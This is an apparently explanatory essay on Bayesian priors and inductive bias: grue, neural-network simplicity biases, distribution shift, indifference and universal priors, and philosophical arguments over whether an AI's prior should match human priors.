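# Should an AI's prior match human priors, and how could it be learned from human judgements?

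## What is a prior, and why can evidence not replace it?

A prior is the set of probabilities that a reasoner gives to hypotheses before seeing a given body of evidence. The term comes from Bayesian statistics. Any learner needs a prior, or something that does the same job, because observations always fit more than one account of the world. If an AI system's prior differs from people's, the same evidence can lead them to different conclusions. This raises the question of whether an AI system should start from the assumptions people hold, or from those they would accept after thinking them over. It also raises the question of whether the system could learn such assumptions from human judgements, as Paul Christiano, a researcher on making AI systems do what people intend, has proposed.

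### Bayes' rule

A hypothesis, in this setting, is a claim that makes some observations more probable than others. The probability it gives to the evidence that actually came in is its likelihood. The posterior is what the prior becomes once the reasoner has taken the evidence into account, and Bayes' rule fixes how to get from one to the other. For two rival hypotheses the rule is simplest in odds:

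posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a gardener finds a drooping tomato plant and considers only two causes, thirst and root rot. She thinks thirst is four times as probable, so her prior odds are 4:1. Then she notices yellow leaves, which she expects on 20 per cent of thirsty plants and 60 per cent of rotting ones. That is a likelihood ratio of 1:3, and multiplying her prior odds by it gives posterior odds of 4:3. She still thinks thirst is more probable, but her probability for it has dropped from 80 per cent to about 57. A neighbour who began at even odds and saw the same leaves would end at 1:3 and treat the plant for rot, even though both of them did the arithmetic correctly.

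More evidence can bring the two closer to agreement. A second, independent symptom with the same likelihood ratio takes the gardener to 4:9 and the neighbour to 1:9, so both now suspect rot. But when two hypotheses give the evidence the same probability, the likelihood ratio is 1:1 and their odds don't change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls this preservation of odds the essence of Bayesian updating.

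The same entry gives the example of a day's fieldwork in which a hundred ravens all turn out to be black. Whether this should make anyone more confident that the next raven will be black depends on the prior. One reasoner might treat each raven's colour as a separate toss of a fair coin. Her probability that the next raven is black stays at one half all day, because she assumes that one raven's colour is no evidence about another's. Another reasoner might start by treating every proportion of black ravens, from none to all, as equally probable. After he sees the hundred ravens, his probability that the next is black is 101/102. Both reasoners obey the laws of probability, so those laws give no grounds for calling the first one mistaken.

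### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman constructed the best-known case of this kind, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* sets out in full. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before some future time t, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before t. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. The hypotheses "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both make it certain that an emerald examined before t will look green, so each such observation has a likelihood ratio of 1:1. A reasoner who began at 1,000:1 in favour of green is still at 1,000:1 after a million emeralds. But the hypotheses disagree about an emerald first examined after t, which will be green on one and blue on the other, and only the prior can favour one prediction over the other.

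Goodman argued that we can't dismiss "grue" just because its definition contains a date. He introduced a matching word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", so to them our word would be the one with a date in it. The two vocabularies are symmetrical, so anyone who objects to the date has already assumed one of them. Waiting until t would let us test "green" against "grue", but there are infinitely many grue-like words with later dates.

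Goodman's own solution was to prefer "green" to "grue" because "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it, and words that pick out the same things, in far more of their past predictions. The choice then depends on human practice. If Goodman was right, a machine with no share in that practice would not have this kind of reason to expect emeralds to be green.

Shared evidence is not guaranteed to wash out differences between priors, though some statisticians and philosophers have hoped that enough of it would. Theorems show that under certain conditions, chiefly that neither of two reasoners rules out anything the other thinks possible, both must be certain that their opinions will merge as evidence accumulates without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the standard worries that being certain of merging does not guarantee it, and that the long run may be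 too long to be useful. Belot's *Objectivity and Bias* goes further and examines a family of problems in which no method can guarantee arriving at the truth. Even where the theorems apply, a reasoner who has to act by a deadline must act on whatever her prior has become by then.

### Inductive bias

Computer scientists met the same difficulty when they tried to build programs that learn from examples. In 1980 Tom Mitchell used the word "bias" for anything, other than strict consistency with the examples, that leads a learner to choose one generalisation over another. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) recounts his proof that a program without such a bias can do no better than memorise the examples. Bias in this sense is now usually called inductive bias, and it acts as a learning system's implicit prior.

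*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives the example of fitting a very high-order polynomial to points on a straight line. Countless curves pass through every point, and most of them oscillate wildly in between. Suppose each coefficient is penalised, and the penalty grows steeply with the power of x that the coefficient multiplies. Of these curves, the straight line has the smallest penalty, so the fitting procedure returns it, even though the polynomial can still represent the others. In Bayesian terms, the penalty is a prior that gives large high-order coefficients little probability. A prior over coefficients induces a prior over curves, which controls the predictions.

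Neural networks, the systems behind most current AI, contain millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Usually no one writes down a prior over the functions a network can express, but researchers can still measure something like one. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) defines a function's prior probability as the chance that a network expresses it when the network's parameters are set at random. The experiments used functions that assign a yes or a no to each of the 128 possible strings of seven binary digits. There are 2^128 such functions, but random networks expressed simple ones far more often, and the probability of a function fell exponentially as its complexity rose.

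"Prior" is a somewhat loose term here. A Bayesian's prior exists before the data and is separate from the rule for updating. A network's preferences come from a mixture of its architecture, the procedure that adjusts its parameters (the optimiser) and the data, and researchers still dispute how much each contributes. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) isolate the architecture's contribution by studying an imaginary learner that picks at random among all the parameter settings that fit the data. They prove that this learner generalises well if some much smaller network could explain the data, because an enormous number of the large network's parameter settings reproduce each small network. Nobody could run such a learner in practice. Real optimisers only approximate its random choice, and *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) points to ways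 that the most common optimiser, stochastic gradient descent, departs from Bayesian updating.

The bias can also change during training. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave language models a modern version of the grue problem. The prompt contained solved sums whose answers were 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. A model that continues the sequence answers 4, and one that subtracts answers 8. The solved sums fit both rules. The researchers tested copies of one model, OLMo3-32B, saved at successive points in its training. On sums of this kind, it scored 81 per cent after 2.17 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text, 0 per cent after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary tests stayed steady throughout. If a person's expectations about arithmetic came and went like this, we would not say that they had a prior.

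### When the cases change

How much the choice of prior matters depends on where the new cases come from. Data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when each training and test case is a separate random draw from the same source. Engineers usually check a system on held-out cases, which they set aside at random before training. A good score on these cases supports a guarantee about average performance on future cases from that source.

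Under these conditions a poor prior costs accuracy, but more data will pay the bill. Wilson gives a standard bound. For errors on a scale from 0 to 1, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √[(ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

where n is the number of training cases and P is the weight that the prior gave to the function that training selected. Any prior will do as long as it does not depend on the data; a bad one only loosens the bound. Set δ at 0.05 and take 10,000 cases. A function with a prior weight of 2 to the power −100 then has a margin of about 0.06, and one with a weight of 2 to the power −1,000 has a margin of about 0.19. With a million cases the margins shrink to about 0.006 and 0.019, and the difference between the priors hardly matters.

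A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system trained on and those people use it on. The bound does not cover such a shift, however large n is. Goodman's time t gives a simple example, with all the training emeralds on one side of it and the test emeralds on the other. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) makes the general point that functions close to the best possible on the training source make nearly the same predictions there, so more data from that source cannot distinguish them.

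This happens in working systems. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records several times, varying only arbitrary details such as the random seed that sets the starting parameters. The copies did equally well on held-out cases, so those results gave no reason to prefer one copy over another, yet the copies behaved differently on tests that departed from the training data. The researchers distinguish this from a more familiar failure, in which a skin-cancer classifier relied on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink did predict cancer in the data, so relying on it improved the classifier's score on held-out cases even though it was the wrong rule.

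The problem is more serious in some settings than in others. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) found that for many shifts, with clear exceptions, the models that do best on the original source also do best on the new one. In *WILDS* (2020), a collection of real-world shifts, results varied between repeated training runs only slightly more on new cases than on old ones, excluding two datasets with small test groups. These findings are reassuring for users of those models, but they are weaker evidence that the data alone determined how the models handle new cases, since models of similar design share much of their inductive bias and may agree for that reason. Language models also routinely face shift, because developers train them on a curated set of tasks and then release them for much wider use. According to *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026),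 no robust technique ensures that the training carries over.

### What "human prior" and "justified" can mean

When the data fit several hypotheses, one might want a machine to choose among them as people do. But "human prior" is ambiguous. It can mean the expectations a child is born with. Language is a standard example. English verbs agree with their subject, not with the nearest noun, but most of the sentences a child hears fit both rules. The rules give different results only in sentences such as "The dogs near the donkey bark," where a singular noun separates a plural subject from its verb. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) uses this contrast to test the biases of language models. Some linguists conclude that children are born with grammatical knowledge, while others, as *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* (2026) explains, credit general-purpose learning.

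There is a similar dispute about objects. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) lists number, space, objects and other minds as domains that infants grasp very early. But *Modeling infant object perception as program induction* (Fränken, Lucas and colleagues, 2023) describes a general learning program that learned from a handful of examples that objects are rigid and persist when hidden. Infants might also learn this quickly rather than be born knowing it, so it is hard to say where the inborn part of a human prior stops.

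"Human prior" can also refer to the beliefs a person brings to a particular dataset. A radiologist who opens a new set of scans already knows anatomy, and her prior for those scans is the posterior from her years of training. Such priors differ from person to person and reflect earlier evidence. They may also contain mistakes that the person would gladly correct. A roulette player may be convinced that red is due after six blacks, then give up the idea once someone explains that the spins are independent. His endorsed prior is the one he would accept after correcting all his opinions in this way. Goodman described this process for logic, where people adjust their rules to fit the inferences they find compelling, and drop inferences that break rules they trust more, until the rules and inferences agree. John Rawls later named the result reflective equilibrium. No one has completed this process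 for all their beliefs, so an endorsed prior is always partly a conjecture about what someone would think.

"Justified" is also ambiguous. It may mean that a prior is likely to be accurate, so that it tends to give high probability to what is true and low probability to what is false. Or it may mean that the prior is rational to hold, which depends on the reasoner's grounds. Someone who bets on a horse because of its name may pick the winner by luck, without having any good reason to expect it to win.

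On most accounts, rationality requires at least coherence. Someone who is 75 per cent confident of a claim and 30 per cent confident of its denial should be willing to pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for one that returns $100 if it is false. If she buys both, she loses $5 whether or not the claim is true. But someone who believes that emeralds are grue can have probabilities that add up to one, and so avoid this guaranteed loss. Many philosophers therefore think rationality requires more than coherence, though they disagree about what.

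Finally, a prior may be justified in the sense that it suits an agent who acts on other people's behalf. A financial adviser may forecast better than her client and have excellent reasons for her forecasts. It could still be wrong for her to invest his savings based on a theory of interest rates that he has never heard of and would reject if he had. If she works from his assumptions instead, she may serve him faithfully even if he loses money as a result.

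## Can a prior be justified without relying on human judgement?

If some prior were correct regardless of what anyone thought, a designer could give it to a machine without consulting people. Philosophers and statisticians have looked for such a prior in the rules of consistency, symmetry and simplicity. Some have also hoped that enough evidence would make the choice of prior unimportant.

### Coherence

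A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person regards as individually fair but is certain to lose money on overall, like the earlier pair that cost $105 and returned $100. Frank Ramsey mentioned the idea only in passing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, and people still disagree about what he meant to show with it.

A bookmaker can construct a Dutch book against someone if and only if her probabilities break the axioms. If her probabilities obey the axioms and every bet is fair by them, her average gain, weighted by those probabilities, is zero, so she can't lose in every case.

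Someone might refuse to bet, so another argument is based on accuracy instead. *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* (Pettigrew, 2021) builds on this argument. Each probability's error is its squared distance from the truth, with truth counted as 1 and falsehood as 0. Someone who gives 0.51 to a claim and 0.51 to its denial has a total error of 0.5002 whether or not the claim is true. Giving 0.50 to each would reduce the total to 0.5000. Any incoherent set of probabilities has a coherent alternative that is closer to the truth in every case, and no coherent set has such an alternative.

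These are good reasons to avoid inconsistency, but they rule out very little else. Schwarz, in *Pettigrew on epistemic risk and the demands of rationality*, imagines a castaway who has seen 17 birds on an island, all of them green. A coherent prior can make it 99 per cent probable that the next bird will be blue. No bookmaker could exploit the castaway for this, and no rival prior is sure to be more accurate, because the next bird might be blue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) notes that the axioms leave the initial probabilities open, apart from giving 1 to what must happen and 0 to what cannot.

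### Indifference and symmetry

If we know of no reason to favour one alternative over another, perhaps we should give them equal probability. John Maynard Keynes, who criticised this rule, named it the principle of indifference. The physicist Edwin Jaynes argued for a more general rule called maximum entropy. The entropy of a distribution, −Σ p log p, measures how evenly it spreads its probability, and Jaynes's rule is to choose the most even distribution that fits what one knows. For an unfamiliar die, the rule gives each face a probability of 1/6. If all we know is that the die's average throw is 4.5 instead of the usual 3.5, the rule gives a six about 35 per cent and a one about 5 per cent.

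Giving every alternative the same probability requires someone to decide first what the alternatives are. Pettigrew's six-year-old godson knew only that Joe, Donald and Jo were running for president in 2020. Joe's chance of winning is 1/3 if the godson treats the three candidates as equally likely to win, but 1/2 if he treats "Joe wins" and "Joe loses" as equally likely.

The problem is worse with continuous quantities. Bas van Fraassen's *Indifference*, a chapter of his *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), describes a factory that makes iron cubes with edges of less than 2 cm. If all lengths between 0 and 2 cm are equally probable, the probability that a cube's edge is under 1 cm is 1/2. But the same cubes have faces of less than 4 square centimetres and volumes of less than 8 cubic centimetres. Spreading the probability evenly over areas gives 1/4, and spreading it evenly over volumes gives 1/8.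 Maximum entropy doesn't help, because the most even distribution over lengths is uneven over volumes.

Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, replied with an older puzzle of the same kind, published by Joseph Bertrand in 1889. Someone tosses a long straw at random onto a circle. How probable is it that the part inside the circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle? The answer is 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4, depending on whether we spread the probability evenly over the straw's distance from the centre, the angles at which it crosses the circumference, or the position of its midpoint. Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, argues that the puzzle can be resolved only by saying either that Bertrand ran several questions together or that he asked one question with one answer.

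Jaynes thought Bertrand's problem had one answer, which we could find by being indifferent between problems rather than events. Bertrand didn't state the circle's exact size or position, so a definite answer must stay the same if we shrink the circle or move it slightly. The even spread over angles fails the first test because it can hold for only one size of circle, and the even spread over midpoints fails the second. Only the even spread over distances passes both tests, which makes the answer 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague then tossed broom straws from a standing position onto a five-inch circle, and the lengths from 128 successful tosses fitted his prediction closely.

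This result is impressive, and Jaynes could point to bigger ones. In the nineteenth century, James Clerk Maxwell used similar reasoning to predict correctly how the viscosity of a gas depends on its density. But we know a good deal about straws and gases. Jaynes accepted that a precise enough machine could toss straws in any pattern. His prediction depends on a fact about people, who can't aim straws well enough to treat one circle differently from another beside it. Alon Drory considered other ways of throwing, such as impaling the straws on darts, and concluded that Jaynes's method "does not make the problem well-posed" (quoted in R-bloggers' *failures and uses of Jaynes' principle of transformation groups*, 2015).

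The same method doesn't determine an answer for the cubes. Suppose the probability that an edge is shorter than a fraction t of the maximum is t^q, for some positive number q. Any such prior keeps its form when we look only at cubes below some smaller limit, so it passes the test of scale. But the probability that an edge is shorter than half the maximum is 1/2 if q = 1, which spreads probability evenly over lengths, and 1/8 if q = 3, which spreads it evenly over volumes. Moving the circle determined the answer for straws, but we can't shift the edge lengths without changing the problem, because they can't fall below zero.

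We could also require lengths and volumes to be treated the same way. A cube with a fraction t of the greatest edge has t³ of the greatest volume, so q would have to equal q/3. Then q must be zero, and every cube has no size. Jaynes had a similar difficulty with a mixture of wine and water that is at least half wine. The probability that it is at least three-quarters wine is 1/2 if we spread the probability evenly over the share of wine, and 1/3 if we spread it evenly over the ratio of water to wine. He did not see how to apply his method, and suggested that such problems have so many symmetries that no prior can satisfy them all.

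### Attitudes to risk

Pettigrew offers another way to choose a prior, without assuming that ignorance calls for equal probabilities. He treats the choice as a decision under uncertainty, with the results judged by accuracy. Someone who has no probabilities yet can't calculate which prior has the highest expected accuracy. For each prior, she ranks the possible accuracy scores from best to worst, multiplies each score by a fixed weight for its rank, and adds up the results. The weights express her attitude to risk, so a cautious person gives the most weight to the worst score and a bold person to the best. She then picks the prior with the highest total. Pettigrew calls this rule the generalised Hurwicz criterion.

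Suppose there are three possible worlds. If the weights rise from the best result to the worst, the rule selects the uniform prior, which gives each world a probability of 1/3. If the weights are 1/2 for the best result, 1/3 for the middle one and 1/6 for the worst, the rule selects those three numbers as the probabilities but does not determine which world gets which, so six priors are equally acceptable. For any coherent prior, there are weights that permit it. Pettigrew accepts this because he thinks rationality allows many attitudes to risk and therefore many priors.

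Caution is a poor basis for learning. In one of Pettigrew's examples, an urn holds either three green balls and one purple, or three purple and one green. Someone will draw a ball, put it back and draw again. There are two possible urns and four possible pairs of colours, which makes eight worlds, and a cautious person gives each a probability of 1/8. Suppose the first ball is green. Four worlds remain, of which two contain the mostly green urn and two have a green second ball. The probability of the mostly green urn and the probability of a green second ball are therefore both still 1/2, as they were before the draw.

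To learn from the draw, she needs a prior on which the probability of drawing a colour from each urn equals that colour's share of the balls in it. If she starts at even odds between the urns, drawing a green ball raises the probability that the urn is the mostly green one to 3/4, and the probability that a second ball will be green to 5/8. But she would pick this prior only if she were bold enough to put at least 9/16 of her weight on the best two of the eight results. Pettigrew considers a version of his rule that would require priors to match the known chances, but he ultimately allows that a person who learns nothing from the urn may still be rational.

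Schwarz thinks this is the account's biggest flaw. On Pettigrew's rule, the cautious castaway can't learn from 17 green birds that the next will probably be green. A bold castaway can, but the rule equally allows her to rearrange her probabilities so that green birds are evidence that the next will be blue. Babic (2025), in a review of the book, objects that people don't choose their beliefs, so they can't use a rule for choosing them. This objection is weaker for a machine, because its designers do make choices that affect its prior. But the rule doesn't determine how bold the machine should be, so the designers would have to decide that themselves.

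### Simplicity

Another idea is to favour simple hypotheses and to measure simplicity by the length of a computer program. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff used this to define a prior over every pattern that a computer could generate. Suppose the data form a string of 0s and 1s, and choose a programming language that can express any computable procedure. The universal prior of a string x is

P(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

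where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x, leaving out any that merely add unnecessary bits to another such program. Roughly speaking, this is the chance of getting x by tossing a coin to write each bit of a program. Some programs stall, so the weights can add up to less than one. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, points out that we must rescale them if we want to avoid Dutch books.

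The prior's main attraction is a property called dominance. For every computable prior Q, there is a positive constant c such that

P(x) ≥ c × Q(x) for every string x.

This is because Q has a program. If that program is k bits long, the universal prior gives it a weight of about 2^(−k), so c is about 2^(−k) too. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains what this means for prediction. Suppose a predictor's loss is log₂(1/p) bits for each observation to which it gave probability p. Then the universal prior's total loss exceeds Q's by at most about k bits, however long the data go on. If the best competing predictor needs a 1,000-bit program, the universal prior's total loss is at most about 1,000 bits greater, even over a billion observations.

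But program length depends on the language. A program written in language A will run in language B if we put an interpreter that translates A into B in front of it. Suppose the interpreter in each direction is 100 bits long. Then each language's prior dominates the other's with c = 2^(−100), so their probabilities for the same string can differ by a factor of up to 2^100, or about 10^30.

Suppose a hypothesis needs 100 more bits in B than in A, while its rival needs the same number in both. A reasoner who uses B needs extra evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2^100 to reach the same odds as one who uses A. A hundred independent observations would be enough if each were twice as probable on the penalised hypothesis as on its rival. An astronomer with a billion measurements can therefore ignore a difference that matters to a doctor with 20 patients. But no amount of past data removes the difference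 if both hypotheses agree about all of those data, as green and grue do. The difference can also be larger than 100 bits. Sterkenburg notes that, for any given string, the ratio between two such priors "can be literally anything", depending on which languages we compare.

The best reply is in Rathmanner and Hutter's *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), which argues that the language matters only when the data are short, and that we can lengthen the data by prepending what we already know. In the extreme case, a machine would read all of scientific knowledge before making its first prediction. This would greatly help to rule out hypotheses that conflict with the scientific record, but it would not help to choose between hypotheses that fit the whole record and differ only in what they predict next.

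Some researchers think a universal prior would be dangerous in an AI system, but a more basic obstacle is that no computer can calculate it. Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument shows why. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence bit by bit, writing 0 whenever the predictor gives a probability of at least one half that the next bit is 1, and writing 1 otherwise. The resulting sequence is computable, yet the predictor never gives more than one half to the bit that comes next. So no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern, and a real system could only approximate the universal prior. This is a very weak requirement because, as Sterkenburg observes, any computable method counts as an approximation if we choose the language and the cut-off to suit it.

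### Agreement in the long run

Defenders of the universal prior often answer the objection about languages by arguing that different priors converge as evidence accumulates. The standard theorem on merging opinions, which David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962, gives a precise condition for this. Suppose one reasoner gives positive probability only to events to which a second reasoner also gives positive probability. The first reasoner must then be certain that, as they share more evidence, the largest difference between their probabilities for any event will shrink to zero.

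The condition is stronger than it looks, because it covers events that take an infinite number of observations to settle. In the earlier raven example, one person treated each bird's colour as the toss of a fair coin, and the other began with every proportion of black ravens equally probable. Neither rules out any finite run of colours. But the first is certain that exactly half of the ravens in an endless sequence will be black, and the second gives this a probability of zero. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to them, and if every raven is black, they will never come to agree about the next one.

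Universal priors meet the condition, since each dominates the others, but Neth shows that their approximations may not. Putnam showed that every computable prior gives zero probability to some computable sequence, and two approximations may rule out different sequences. In that case, agreement is no longer guaranteed. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart also prove that if one reasoner gives positive probability to something that another rules out, she must give some probability to their shared evidence driving them towards complete disagreement.

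Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't limit how long agreement takes. Suppose a coin lands heads either three-quarters or one-quarter of the time, and the true figure is three-quarters. Someone who starts at a billion to one against the truth will reach even odds after about 38 tosses on average. Someone who starts at 10^900 to one against it will need about 3,800. Both meet the theorem's condition when we compare them with a person who starts at even odds, because neither gives the truth a probability of zero. However many tosses we allow, some prior that meets the condition will still be far from agreement, so we can't say how long agreement will take without specifying which priors we are comparing.

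### Choosing a symmetry or a language

A designer who accepts all this can reject incoherent priors, and priors that give zero probability to hypotheses she wants the machine to be able to learn. She can use symmetry where she knows enough about how the data arise, as Jaynes did with the straws. Beyond that, she has to choose what to treat alike or which language to measure simplicity in.

She could choose a language by lottery, but then she would have no reason to trust the machine's predictions. She could look for the most natural language, but Rathmanner and Hutter explored this without reaching a conclusion, and Sterkenburg says that arguments for a preferred language "look suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases". Or she could pick a language whose basic operations resemble nature's, but physicists learned about nature from evidence, using priors that already favoured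 hypotheses like "all emeralds are green". In practice, she will probably rely on what seems reasonable to her and her colleagues.

The formal rules don't select one prior, so someone has to choose, but that doesn't show that people choose well. An engineer may measure simplicity in Python because she happens to know Python, and nobody would take her familiarity with it as evidence about emeralds. Sterkenburg concludes that a prior is, strictly speaking, unjustified, and that the useful work is finding out which kinds of data its assumptions suit. Schwarz, by contrast, holds that rationality requires more than consistency, and that anyone who has seen 17 green birds ought to expect more green ones. He offers examples rather than a formula for such requirements, and much of their force comes from the reader's agreement that the castaway who expects a blue bird is unreasonable.

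## Is a prior justified because people hold it or would endorse it on reflection?

Most people agree that a castaway who has seen 17 green birds and expects the next one to be blue is unreasonable. Several philosophers have argued that the human standards of inference behind this agreement have some authority of their own, beyond describing how people think. If they are right, a designer who gives a machine a human prior gives it a justified one.

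### What "reasonable" means

Peter Strawson made the most direct case for this in his *Introduction to Logical Theory* (1952). He argued that being reasonable means proportioning belief to the strength of the evidence, and that the evidence for a generalisation is strong when its favourable instances are many and varied. Asking whether induction is reasonable is then like asking whether the legal system as a whole is legal. We judge whether a parking fine is legal by checking it against the law, and there is no further law against which to check the whole system.

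Critics such as L. J. Cohen and Wesley Salmon replied that this explains how people use the word "reasonable" but not why anyone should reason that way. Salmon added that it makes knowledge a matter of convention, since another community could adopt other rules and nobody could show that either set was better. Hutcheson (1985), in *Vindicating Strawson*, answers that the critics mistook one of Strawson's arguments for his whole position. Strawson also distinguished the success of induction from its rationality. Its success depends on the world, because every regularity could break down tomorrow. But if that happened, it would be rational to expect more irregularity, and this too would be proportioning belief to evidence. We would also rely on induction to judge a rival method, such as guessing, because we would have grounds for trusting the guesses if they usually turned out right and for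 ignoring them if they usually turned out wrong.

This is a decent defence of induction in general, but a prior has to be much more specific. Hutcheson himself says that Strawson was defending only very general truths, not any particular set of inductive rules. "All emeralds are grue" has the same number of favourable instances as "all emeralds are green", in the same variety of circumstances. Someone who expects blue emeralds after time t can therefore say that she has proportioned her belief to the evidence, and Strawson's definition doesn't show that she hasn't. The argument about guessing doesn't favour human priors either. If a machine with very strange assumptions kept predicting well, by our own standards we ought to trust it, at least on cases like those we had tested it on.

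### Rules and intuitions

In *The New Riddle of Induction*, Goodman (1954) held that the mutual adjustment of rules and inferences justifies induction just as it justifies logic, and that "in the agreement achieved lies the only justification needed for either". He compared this to defining the word "tree". We look for a definition that covers what people already call trees, then use it to settle doubtful cases. Sometimes the definition even overrules common usage, as when we define "fish" to exclude whales. So Goodman's view does not justify every habit people have.

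Huber (2017), in *On the Justification of Deduction and Induction*, doubts that our rules agree with the inferences people accept, even in logic. From "Athens is the capital of Greece" it follows that "Athens is the capital of Greece or the moon is made of cheese." Many people reject this inference, yet few logicians have tried to change the rule that permits it. Goodman could answer that we are still adjusting our rules and judgements to fit each other. The philosopher Paul Grice explained that we expect speakers to be informative and relevant, so a valid inference can still be an odd thing to say. Someone who accepts this explanation can keep the rule and understand why the inference sounded wrong.

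Huber's second complaint, which is harder to answer, is that Goodman moves from how people make predictions to how they ought to make them. Huber thinks a rule is justified only as a means to some end. The rules of logic, for example, are justified for someone who wants never to infer a falsehood from truths, because logicians have proved that the rules never allow this. To justify a prior in the same way, we would have to name an end and show that the prior serves it, which we can't do just by pointing out that people accept the prior.

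Rudolf Carnap spent almost thirty years trying to write down the rules of induction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains, he required a prior to obey the laws of probability, give a nonzero probability to every complete description of the world, and treat individuals alike. In the earlier raven example, the reasoner who learns nothing from a hundred black ravens and the one who comes to expect another both meet all three requirements.

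Almost everyone sides with the reasoner who learns, but Carnap's three requirements don't explain why. Late in his life he wrote that we know what rationality requires through "inductive intuition". He admitted that this looked circular, but thought deductive logic was in exactly the same situation. He also thought it would be hopeless to try to convince someone of anything in inductive logic if they were "inductively blind" and couldn't tell good steps from bad ones in even the simplest cases.

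Huber points out that Carnap had long denied that we can know any substantive truth without experience, yet his appeal to intuition commits him to many such truths. The comparison with blindness doesn't help much either. A colour-blind man can discover that he is missing something by giving the same numbered balls of wool to several strangers, one at a time, and seeing that they all sort them the same way. But he needs induction to learn anything from this. Someone whose inductive habits were the reverse of ours would conclude that the next stranger will probably sort the wool differently. She would have her own intuitions about induction, and by their standard Carnap would be unable to see which inferences are sound.

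### Opposite habits

In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines minds that think simpler theories are less likely to be true, and that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. Asked why they keep using priors that never work, they answer, "Because it's never worked for us before!", because by their own rule a long run of failures is a good reason to expect success.

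Yudkowsky doesn't claim to have an argument that would convert them. He argues that we can examine our assumptions only with the minds we have, and that doing so is different from declaring an assumption off limits. He contrasts this with a sheet of paper that reads "Everything on this sheet of paper is true" and "The mass of a helium atom is 20 grams". We reject the paper because we can't plausibly explain how it came to match the facts about helium. He thinks we can give such an explanation for human brains, which natural selection shaped. He values consistency as a way of being right, not for its own sake, and thinks we should drop a principle that fails our own examination.

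The essay doesn't explain how to tell good loops from bad ones, but one partial test is whether a rule still supports itself when it succeeds. Ordinary induction does, and it loses that support when it fails. The opposite reasoners' rule supports itself only while it fails. If it started to succeed, they would have to expect it to fail soon, and would lose their reason for using it. We can see this difference without assuming that induction works, though it won't persuade the opposite reasoners, who don't think past success is a good sign.

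Endorsement on reflection doesn't help with "grue", though. Before time t, someone who expects grue emeralds can see from her record that her way of reasoning has worked as well as ours, and endorse it. A machine whose prior differed from ours only about cases that nobody had yet seen could endorse its prior on the same grounds, so our endorsement of our own prior can't show that ours is better.

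### The gambler's fallacy

The rules people reason by may also be bad. In *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning*, Stich and Nisbett (1980) argued that if Goodman were right, some plain mistakes would be justified. The roulette player in the earlier example gave up his belief that red was due once someone explained that the spins were independent. But Henry Coppée, a philosophy professor, taught the same fallacy in an 1874 logic textbook. He wrote that if a face of a die hasn't come up in very many throws, its chance of coming up grows until it is close to certainty.

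In another of their examples, 581 of 664 patients who had a treatment recovered, as did 287 of 328 who didn't have it. The recovery rate is 87.5 per cent in both groups. Yet given figures like these, many people conclude that the treatment works, because most of those who had it got better, and they are prepared to defend the rule behind this conclusion.

A follower of Goodman can say that such people haven't reflected enough. Stich and Nisbett agree that teaching often works. When they asked believers in the gambler's fallacy how past throws could change the odds of later ones without affecting the dice, many gave up the belief. But they also made a few people doubt the correct view, by arguing that a fair coin must come out roughly even in the long run, so extra tails must follow a long run of heads. They stopped before converting anyone, for what they called obvious moral reasons. They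 concluded that reflection needn't have a unique outcome, because suitable guidance could lead many people to accept or reject a large number of rules, good and bad.

A few people wavering after hearing one side is weak evidence for that conclusion. The argument for extra tails also contains an error that more reflection would probably expose. Suppose a coin lands heads ten times in a row and then splits the next thousand tosses evenly. The share of heads is then 510 out of 1,010, or about 50.5 per cent, which is close to half without any extra tails. I think most people who heard both arguments and did this calculation would settle on the right answer.

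Arithmetic can't settle every case, however. Someone might believe that a roulette wheel works like a bag of red and black balls drawn without replacement. On that prior, each black makes red more probable. The prior is coherent, so showing that it is a bad one for roulette wheels takes evidence about wheels, which reflection alone won't supply.

Stich and Nisbett next considered the view that a rule is justified if the recognised experts on inference would accept it on reflection. This view condemns the gambler's fallacy. But it also implies that someone who says "the experts reject this rule, but they are wrong and it is justified" has contradicted himself, when he may only be rash. They finally concluded that calling a rule justified means saying that it matches the reflective practice of whichever people the speaker considers appropriate. They thought that disputes about who is appropriate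 resemble political disputes, and that some cannot be resolved rationally. Stich later argued, in *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*, that we cannot use reflective equilibrium to choose between different ways of thinking.

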